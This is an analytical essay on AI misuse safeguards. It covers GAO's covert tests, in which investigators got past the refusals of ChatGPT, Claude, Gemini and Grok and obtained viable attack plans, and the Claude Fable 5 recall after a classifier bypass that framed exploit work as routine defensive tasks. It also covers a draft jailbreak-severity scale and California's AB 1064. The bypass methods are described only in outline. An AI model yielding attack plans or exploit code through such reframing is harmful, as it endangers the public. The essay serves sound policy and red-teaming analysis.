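Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked GAO to examine how people could use commercial AI for malicious purposes. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 16 October and made public on 18 November, describes two scenarios that its investigators chose after talking to experts. In one, the attacker wants to build an explosive device and cause mass casualties, and in the other, to cause economic harm by damaging the electrical grid.

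The investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used AI platforms as of April 2026. They randomly assigned two to each scenario and ran one test per platform. All four produced information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, including a method and specific targets, and three also suggested when to strike. Each test took less than 12 hours. GAO identified the platforms only as A to D in its published results, and withheld the prompts and the technical content of the plans.

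In each test, the platform's safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended the account. The investigators then got past these safeguards with what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques".

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the report, describes the method in more detail. The investigators used individual accounts under invented identities, posing as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began with prompts prepared from published research, which failed on all four platforms. They succeeded only after they started adapting to each platform's replies. They had planned to stop a test after 24 working hours without a feasible result, but they got one on every platform in under 12.

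GAO's prepared prompts failed, which fits the finding by Nasr and colleagues that testing with fixed lists of old attacks makes defences look much stronger than they are. If GAO had stopped there, it would have reported that all four platforms were safe.

Account monitoring also did little in these tests. According to Brinsa, one company suspended the covert account after the testing ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and GAO could not tell whether a safeguard or an error caused this. A late response still has some value, because a real attacker needs time to prepare after getting a plan. But closing an account leaves the attacker with the plan, and it helps the police only if the company also contacts them.

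### How GAO checked the plans

GAO investigators researched the plans, carried out surveillance, located suggested materials and visited suggested sites, but did not build a device or attack anything. They also interviewed specialists, including a bomb squad commander and a director at an association of electric companies. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that, according to Kevin Walsh of GAO, the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect.

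One plan misplaced roads and another overlooked a physical obstacle at the site, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026). An attacker who visited the site first would probably notice such errors, so they are not much of a safeguard.

According to Brinsa, GAO uses "viable" to mean that somebody "would likely be able to carry out" plans made with the information. It doesn't mean the attack would succeed, which also depends on traffic, weather and the police. GAO did not verify every step, for reasons of safety and time, so the finding is an expert judgement about written plans, backed by some real-world checks.

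### Three answers out of 325

OpenAI gave GAO a very different account of the same test. The company reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and concluded that three, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policy, Brinsa reports. Walsh described a similar conversation with a company he did not name. Its representatives said that a third of more than 300 prompts had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to redirections towards something less harmful.

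"That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" Walsh said, according to FedScoop. He added that GAO had still obtained the information it was after.

OpenAI's figure and GAO's finding can both be correct, because OpenAI counted individual answers and GAO counted whole attempts. A few harmful answers may be enough for an attacker, and even a low failure rate will probably produce them over hundreds of prompts. The investigators may also have used answers that broke no policy when read alone, the problem Glukhov and colleagues described.

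A chatbot could comply with a law requiring models to handle 99% of harmful requests properly and still give a persistent user a complete plan within a day. A better requirement would apply to the user's whole attempt rather than to each request.

Of the other companies, Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it works to improve safety with each release. Mascaro reports that Anthropic accepted that a persistent enough user can make a model produce harmful material and said it took the finding seriously, but could not verify GAO's results. Anthropic also objected to the comparison between models. In its letter, quoted by FedScoop, it said it designs safeguards "on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated" and therefore uses several layers.

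Anthropic is right that the tests can't rank the models, since each platform faced only one scenario, once. But its point about layers is less convincing here, because GAO attacked finished products with whatever layers the companies had switched on for those subjects, and the layers together did not stop it. GAO's scenarios probably fell largely outside the narrow range of subjects Anthropic's classifiers cover. That would fit the institute's finding that protection is much weaker outside biology.

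All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the spring. This may well be true, but confirming it would require repeating the tests.

GAO's report ends with observations and has no recommendations section. GAO expects AI providers to keep refining their safeguards and calls misuse a growing risk to national and economic security. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027, wants to go further and has announced that one of the committee's first hearings will be about AI risks and ways to improve safety.

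### What the two designs can show

All four test attempts succeeded, which proves that each of the most popular platforms could fail against common techniques. Walsh's conclusion that the products "are not fully in the control of the companies" is fair. The tests do not provide a failure rate, though. They were not a random sample of all such attempts, because a single agency ran one test on each platform and covered only two subjects. Even in a random sample, a true success rate as low as 47% would produce four successes out of four about one time in twenty.

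Hassan's claim that a terrorist can log on and have a concrete playbook in less than 12 hours also goes further than the evidence. GAO's investigators only pretended to know little about AI, and GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

GAO's 12 hours and the institute's seven aren't comparable because they measure different tasks. GAO timed the production of one complete plan involving explosives or the electrical grid, while the institute timed the development of a general technique for getting answers about biological misuse, which an attacker could reuse.

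A company cannot prepare for covert testing or treat the testers' accounts differently. Covert testing also tests the company's account monitoring, which a test arranged with the developer might leave out. The institute's approach is better for measuring progress, because its experts can test new models over several years and the developers can fix the flaws they find. However, it depends on the companies' cooperation, and its experts are much more skilled than most attackers.

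GAO could get a failure rate by repeating its test on a larger scale. If five separate teams each tried both scenarios on all four platforms, they would run 40 tests. At 12 hours each, that is 480 hours, or about 12 weeks' work for one person, which is a small amount of work for a government. GAO could run the same tests again six months later to see whether the companies' improvements had made a difference.

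### Whether a bypass adds danger

GAO acknowledges on its summary page for *Artificial Intelligence* that the information "wasn't new". The platforms added speed by turning it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. All four tests used a chatbot, so GAO did not measure how long the same investigators would have needed with a search engine and a library.

Researchers call the added danger "uplift", meaning the probability that someone succeeds with AI minus the probability that the same person succeeds without it. A jailbreak shows only that the model answered. The answer might be wrong, easy to find elsewhere, or useless to someone without the skill to act on it. The UK AI Security Institute warns, alongside its 40-fold comparison, that a model's compliance does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

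The institute has also measured uplift directly by asking non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those with access to leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded (a hypothetical figure), about 54% of the AI group would have.

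*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI models help novices carry out laboratory work. The study randomly divided 153 novices into a group that could use AI models and a group that had only the internet. Both groups attempted real laboratory tasks modelled on a procedure from virus research. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core set of tasks, which was not a significant difference.

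So few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with a small benefit or none, and make a very large one unlikely for the models of mid-2025.

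The trial compared AI with no AI, so it can't isolate the effect of guardrails. If a model refused to answer, the AI group would do worse, just as it would if the model had given a bad answer. Testing the guardrails would take three groups, one with no AI, one with a guarded model and one with an unguarded model. The guardrails' benefit would be the difference in success between the last two groups. If the unguarded model gave novices no advantage over the internet, jailbreaking the guarded model wouldn't give them one either.

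The two experiments with novices are compatible. AI models are very good at finding and organising information, which is most of the work in writing a protocol. Carrying out a protocol also takes steady hands, practice and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. The institute reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This is weak evidence that heavier use caused the success, because determined people may both ask more questions and do better anyway.

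This makes the laboratory trial less reassuring about GAO's scenarios than about viruses, because a good plan contributes more to an attack that requires less manual skill. The trial's result will also soon be outdated. In mid-2025, the UK AI Security Institute first saw models outperform experts at diagnosing problems from laboratory photographs, which is the kind of help a novice in the laboratory lacks.

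Software can carry out the steps of a computer crime, so there may be hardly any gap between planning one and committing it. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a February 2026 case in which an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack. The attacker reportedly used stolen login details to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. Much of the programming for such an attack is ordinary work that a model has little reason to refuse, so AI can add danger even when nobody bypasses a guardrail. A second login check would have made the stolen passwords much less useful, regardless of how the models responded.

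The institute does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, but it argues that strong defences on the most capable models delay dangerous abilities from becoming cheap and widely available. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software or stockpiling vaccines. A jailbreak that takes a specialist a day to find shortens the delay only a little if it stays private, but it can end the delay the same day if it appears on a public forum and works for beginners.

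## The recall of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

GAO and the UK AI Security Institute published their findings without making any company withdraw a model. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department restricted the model so tightly that Anthropic turned it off for everyone three days after its release. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, describes this as the government's first use of export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, and Anthropic replied that no developer could build them.

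### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing. Both use the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

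This arrangement depends heavily on the classifiers. Uren (2026), in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*, points out that a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would give every customer the full abilities of Mythos 5. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the staff working on these safeguards. The technology site VKTR reports that outside testers in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Anthropic also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate any attack that got through.

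In July Anthropic published a list of what Fable's cybersecurity classifiers should block. "Dual use" here means work that both attackers and defenders do. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, breaking into a client's network to test it | Block |
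| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow, with some blocked by mistake |

Anthropic knows that many of the requests it blocks are probably harmless. It calls these requests a safety margin, which it made larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin also makes jailbreaks less useful. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier scores requests from 0 (clearly safe) to 1 (clearly harmful), and that an attacker's disguise lowers every score by 0.3. If the classifier blocks scores above 0.7, a harmful request that would have scored 0.9 now scores 0.6 and gets through. If it blocks scores above 0.1, it still stops that request, and the disguise lets through only requests that would have scored between 0.1 and 0.4, most of them harmless. But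 the lower threshold also blocks every ordinary question that scores 0.2. The protection disappears if an attacker finds a disguise that lowers harmful scores much further.

### From release to shutdown

A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its release. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that the hacker had overcome only the model's own refusals and that the separate classifiers still worked. It added that some of the published answers came from a different model and that the rest contained only public information. Anthropic was using "jailbreak" more narrowly than most researchers, who normally count getting past refusal training as a jailbreak.

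The Amazon report had far greater consequences. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and belongs to Project Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials on a call about something else. They urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

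An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat without explaining it. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed government approval before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had turned both models off worldwide.

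Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers found automated work stopped halfway through, and that companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Defenders also lost Mythos 5. Mozilla had used an earlier version to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, which it then fixed, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*. European politicians took the shutdown as a warning about depending on American AI.

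Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday. The talks had stalled by the following Tuesday but later resumed. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the group comprised more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July after 19 days offline.

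### What the Amazon researchers found

Amazon told reporters that it does not disclose details of its discussions with governments, so public knowledge of the report comes from people who have read it. The fullest account is by Katie Moussouris, a security expert who helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty and serves on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

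In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post on the website of her company, Luta Security, Moussouris explains that the researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on public code with known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but complied with a request for routine defensive work. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing repairs. Moussouris argues that the model was doing its job, because defenders need to find flaws, fix them and check that the fixes work.

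Anthropic's own description of the bypass changed slightly. On 12 June, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said the technique had identified a few minor, known flaws. On 30 June, Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It still classed the bypass as minor and within the safety margin. That classification is hard to reconcile with its July list, which includes exploit writing among the high-risk activities it intends to block.

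There is better evidence that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others reached similar conclusions. TechSpot reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed the research and said it contained valid findings but "no unique capabilities" that justified such a reaction.

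Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Stamos also organised an open letter against the controls, and that nearly 150 security leaders signed it. The letter is good evidence of what the profession thought about restricting these models, but weak evidence about the bypass, since Moussouris wrote that her fellow signatories had not yet read the Amazon report.

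In these comparisons, the researchers used known and planted flaws, which other models could find too, so the results do not show whether the technique would also have worked on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. To settle that, somebody would have to try the bypass on much harder code and compare Fable 5 with both Mythos 5 and the weaker models. Anthropic's June posts report no such comparison. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* says that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, but it gives no technical evidence, and everyone who has publicly described reading the report contradicts this claim. Most likely, a safeguard failed without making attackers more dangerous.

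### The administration's case

Most of the government's case comes from unnamed officials, and the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic was challenging that label in court.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the main public account. He wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that officials had reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. He denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding had caused the order. People close to the company say it never refused to fix anything and received no details of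 the problem on the first call.

The two sides also disagree about what happened before the release. Officials told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. This is true but proves little, because Anthropic had said so publicly at launch and every other model on the market could also be jailbroken. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release. In an earlier Axios article, a source close to the company said only that officials had known about the release and had not objected.

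The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects the government's most sensitive networks, reportedly wanted controls before Fable 5 came out. According to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, security officials had lost trust in Anthropic after it gave about 50 more organisations access to an earlier Mythos model, including a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. After the recall, the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged Anthropic's first fixes inadequate, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

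Anthropic, by contrast, writes that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The two accounts are compatible, since safeguards can be strong overall and still fail against one technique, but each comes from an interested party. Semafor also reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. According to Nolan, it was unclear what evidence supported this, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

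The government did have a reason to act quickly, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, and a serious bypass would have exposed abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. On 12 June officials could not be sure how serious this bypass was, and pausing the model for a few days of testing would have been defensible. Even some people who doubted that the bypass was serious believed that Anthropic should have cooperated more. Uren writes that the company should simply have agreed to reassess its guardrails. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi concludes that there was no jailbreak, but that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down anyway.

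Still, a 90-minute deadline without technical details was a poor way to get a safeguard repaired. Engineers cannot train a classifier to recognise a technique that nobody has described to them. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon had already told Anthropic about the bypass. If so, the delay in sharing details is especially hard to defend, because officials could have confirmed that they meant the same one.

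### Guardrails that nobody can bypass

According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted during the talks that Anthropic build guardrails for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. Sacks described a narrower demand, that Anthropic fix one particular jailbreak. Anthropic said Lutnick's letter did not specify the security concern, which left unclear which demand the company had to meet.

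A developer can usually fix a known bypass by adding examples of it to a classifier's training data, but it has no comparable way to show that every other attack will fail. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic said it suspected that no company could currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks. It wrote that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to jailbreaks that unlock some information in specific circumstances, and that somebody would probably find universal jailbreaks too. It aimed to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to find, and to monitor usage so it could quickly shut down attacks that worked.

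This position suited Anthropic, which wanted its product back online, but independent evidence supports it. By December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. The institute also tested Fable 5 before its launch, and Anthropic said on 12 June that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for that model. Several security experts told Herrera and Nolan that all current models can be jailbroken in some way and that nobody knows of a technical fix. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* adds that OpenAI has said much the same about prompt injection, a related attack in which hidden instructions hijack a model.

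Anthropic's earlier warnings made its position less convincing. The Decoder cites Amodei's 2023 remark that a jailbreak could one day be "life or death". Officials who had spent months hearing how dangerous Mythos was had some reason to be alarmed when Amazon told them that its public version had a vulnerability. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, made a similar point to Scientific American, although he called the restriction a "very blunt instrument".

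Anthropic's boldest claim was that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading developers. Taken literally, the claim is right, because if one narrow jailbreak is enough for a recall, every leading model qualifies, including those already on sale. Moussouris also wrote that no new frontier models could be released under such a standard.

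The administration's stated rule was narrower. An official told Axios that only models at or above the level set by Mythos would have to go through the government before release, because models below it did not pose the same threat. The rule would not have applied to GPT-5.5, even though it could find the same flaws, because the concern was what else a jailbroken Fable 5 might do. It would have covered a growing share of new releases as other companies caught up with Mythos.

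Anthropic's fears gained some support in early July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was still on hold after the government had allowed only a limited preview. OpenAI argued that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them.

But the government did not hold anyone to the standard of perfection for long. It let Fable 5 return with a classifier that still misses a small share of attempts at the reported technique, and OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra broadly, despite rating its hacking ability as Critical. Anthropic was right that the literal standard would halt releases, but the government never applied it consistently enough to do so.

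A milder rule, under which each newly reported jailbreak takes a model offline until the developer fixes it, could still be very disruptive. If each fix took 19 days, as this one did, and testers reported another jailbreak 30 days after each return, the model would be unavailable about 39% of the time. A workable rule would let developers fix minor jailbreaks while the model stays online and require shutdowns only for serious ones. That requires an agreed way to tell minor jailbreaks from serious ones, which neither side had in June.

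### The legal basis for the directive

The government did not publish its order or explain the legal basis for it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the most likely authority as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under this law, the Commerce Department can send a company a private letter saying it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department regularly sends such letters to companies that export chips or chipmaking equipment to China, usually about specific customers, but it had never sent one covering every foreign national.

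The order applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed exports" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as exporting it to that person's country. The rule suits an engineer handing over confidential designs better than a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, most of whom never see the technology itself.

Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He argued that the authorities it relied on were not written for publicly available AI systems, especially when customers send requests to a model without receiving a copy of it. The order might also conflict with the First Amendment, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

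Peter Swire, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Scientific American that the government's real aim was to block everyone, including Americans, from using the models. A US official's account to Axios supports him. The official said that when Amodei called Lutnick that night, having realised that the models would have to go offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If Swire is right, the government used an export law to stop domestic sales, which it otherwise had no obvious power to stop.

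Anthropic complied and negotiated, so these questions were still open when the government lifted the controls. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours stricter oversight of AI, made a similar demand in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. He said export restrictions on leading models might sometimes be justified, but questioned whether objective security concerns had driven these. An executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary system of government testing.

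### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic got Fable 5 back online by training a classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

The figure covers only the technique that Anthropic trained the classifier to stop, so it is no guide to how well the classifier would stop a new one. A better test would measure how long skilled, paid testers take to find a variation that works.

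Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but has not said how much more often. Moussouris had predicted this. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so they now get weaker help with everyday security work, while attackers can use foreign and open-weight models instead. Her company sells help with managing software flaws, but Anthropic itself admits the trade-off she describes.

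The security benefit may also be small. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws and produce the same exploit in Anthropic's own tests. If the Amazon technique worked only on easy flaws, the new classifier barely hinders attackers. The classifier is useful mainly if the technique could also have exposed harder flaws that only a Mythos-level model can find, and the published tests do not rule this out.

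Anthropic also promised to give government officials early access to major new models and their safeguards, provide staff to help test them, and report significant jailbreaks quickly. It will set aside computing power for joint research and work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry. Some of this continued arrangements nearly two years old. Bove notes that Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to make peace, since it was preparing to go public and investors would worry about a government that could turn off its products.

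### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because the two sides had no common measure of a jailbreak's severity. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began to draft one, which scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already widely available.
- *Breadth* is the number of different offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
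- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could learn the technique in the first place.

A fuller version from early July adds up the four scores to place the jailbreak on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the result, for example if no fix is available soon, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. In late November Anthropic still described this version as an early draft.

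Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner can detect it.

The Amazon bypass would also be rated CJS-0 under this method if Anthropic's comparisons with other models are right. That rating favours the company that proposed the method, but measuring the danger a bypass adds is still more sensible than treating every bypass alike.

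The method has two weaknesses. The baseline rises whenever any company releases a more capable model with poor safeguards, so a jailbreak's severity score can fall while the total danger grows. The score also depends on how hard the testers tried. If they use a technique only on easy flaws, it will appear to add nothing, even if it might have helped with hard ones. An independent body such as CAISI could reduce the second problem by repeating each reported jailbreak on a standard set of difficult tasks before scoring it. A regulator would still have to decide which level justifies taking a model offline.

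## California's attempt to bar chatbots that could harm children

California's legislature passed AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act, nine months before officials reportedly demanded guardrails for Claude Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. The bill's standard was similarly strict. It would have kept companion chatbots from anyone under 18 unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 and signed a milder bill, SB 243. In September 2026 he signed a successor that covers more kinds of harm but requires only reasonable measures to prevent them.

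### What AB 1064 would have required

The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as one that simulates a lasting human relationship by using earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition excludes customer service and workplace tools but can include general-purpose chatbots. *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an analysis by the legislature's staff, gives a version of ChatGPT as an example.

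A company could not have offered such a chatbot to a child if it was foreseeably capable of:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drinking, drug use or disordered eating
- offering therapy without a licensed professional's supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
- encouraging the child to hurt others or break the law
- having erotic or sexually explicit conversations with the child
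- putting agreement with the user ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety
- pursuing engagement at the expense of the guardrails against the other five harms.

The state's attorney general could have sought $25,000 for each violation. A child who was harmed, or the child's parents, could have sued for compensation and punitive damages.

### A ban on a capability

A swimming pool owner who is sued over a drowning can defend the case by showing that the pool had a fence, lifeguards and warning signs, because a duty of reasonable care depends on what the owner did. A law banning any pool in which a child could foreseeably drown would close every pool, no matter how careful the owner was.

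AB 1064 was closer to the second kind of law. A chatbot that encourages self-harm in one conversation in ten million is still capable of it, and a company that handles 100 million conversations a day would expect ten such cases daily. Testing cannot rule out such rare failures in a system that writes open-ended text.

The word "foreseeably" would have excused failures that nobody could have anticipated. But developers can foresee most of the failures on the list, because they know that their models sometimes produce harmful text and publish reports about it. The word might also have discouraged testing, since a company that looked hard for failures would have produced evidence against itself. A court could have read the phrase more leniently, for instance as covering only harms that are likely in ordinary use. But the bill named no test, failure rate or set of precautions that would satisfy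 it.

### What the trade groups called unworkable

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) sent the industry's main letter against the bill, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids* (2025), on 18 August on behalf of itself and four other business groups. The letter uses the word "unworkable" for a provision against knowingly or recklessly using a child's personal information to train a chatbot, not for guardrails. It gives the example of a parent who asks for a birthday poem and includes a ten-year-old's date of birth. A company that trained on its customers' prompts would have had to search them for such details or stop using them. Legislators removed this provision before the final vote and added the exclusion for customer service that the groups had requested.

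TechNet, a trade group that had joined the letter, used the word more broadly in September. Its California director, Robert Boykin, said AB 1064 "imposes vague and unworkable restrictions" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*).

The complaint about vagueness was fair for some of the listed harms. In a later letter quoted in the legislature's analysis, the CCIA-led coalition asks what a chatbot should tell a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa is real, or a child whose parent may be dying. A kind answer could have violated the bill's fifth item. The coalition also points out that ordinary weight-loss advice could encourage a user with an undisclosed eating disorder. Sexual conversations with children and encouragement of suicide are much easier to recognise, so these examples do not help a company whose chatbot engages in either.

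The groups also warned of lawsuits and raised constitutional objections. A July statement from CCIA (2025) predicted "costly legal exposure", especially for small companies. CCIA's *Floor Alert* (2025) argued that children have a First Amendment right to receive information and cited the Supreme Court decision that struck down California's limits on selling violent video games to minors.

Their most influential argument was that the bill amounted to a ban. The coalition could not see how a general-purpose model would comply without shutting out everyone under 18. This is right about chatbots that fit the bill's definition of a companion, but companies could have changed their products to fall outside it. A chatbot had to have all three features to count as a companion, and one of them, memory between conversations, is an ordinary software function that a company can turn off with certainty.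 A homework tutor that kept no record of its users would not have been covered. Children would have lost some convenience and personalisation but would still have had access to AI.

### The case for keeping unsafe products from children

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, told Lima-Strong that companies releasing companion chatbots to children should make them "safe by design". According to the bill's findings, letting children use these chatbots without adequate protection is a reckless experiment, and companies are responsible for ensuring that their products do not foreseeably endanger children. On this view, a company has no right to offer children a chatbot it cannot make safe for them, and the technical difficulty of doing so is a reason to withhold it.

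The reply is strongest for products made mainly for companionship. A child who loses access to a simulated girlfriend has alternatives, and adults could still have used the same chatbot. Character.AI, a company that sells such characters, announced its own ban on users under 18 about two weeks after the veto, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) notes. The reply is weaker for a general assistant that a 17-year-old uses mostly for schoolwork, since losing access also means losing its benefits.

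Bauer-Kahan later compared chatbots with cribs and car seats, which manufacturers have to make safe, according to the Associated Press's *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). The comparison supports regulation, but not the wording of AB 1064. A crib has to meet defined standards, such as a limit on the gap between its bars, but its maker does not have to prove that no child could ever get hurt in it.

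### The veto and SB 243

AB 1064 passed the Senate 31 to 6 and the Assembly 60 to 8. In his veto message, Newsom called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" but said its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors using the chatbots. He argued that teenagers need to learn how AI works and how to judge what it produces, which they can't do without using it. He did not mention the First Amendment or the cost of lawsuits. He promised to work on a new bill the following year.

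Critics saw the decision as a victory for lobbyists. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) quotes Bauer-Kahan as saying she was "sorely disappointed" that Newsom had sided with the industry over bereaved families. TechNet and another trade group, the Chamber of Progress, each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2025, on this and other bills. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored AB 1064, reported about $94,000.

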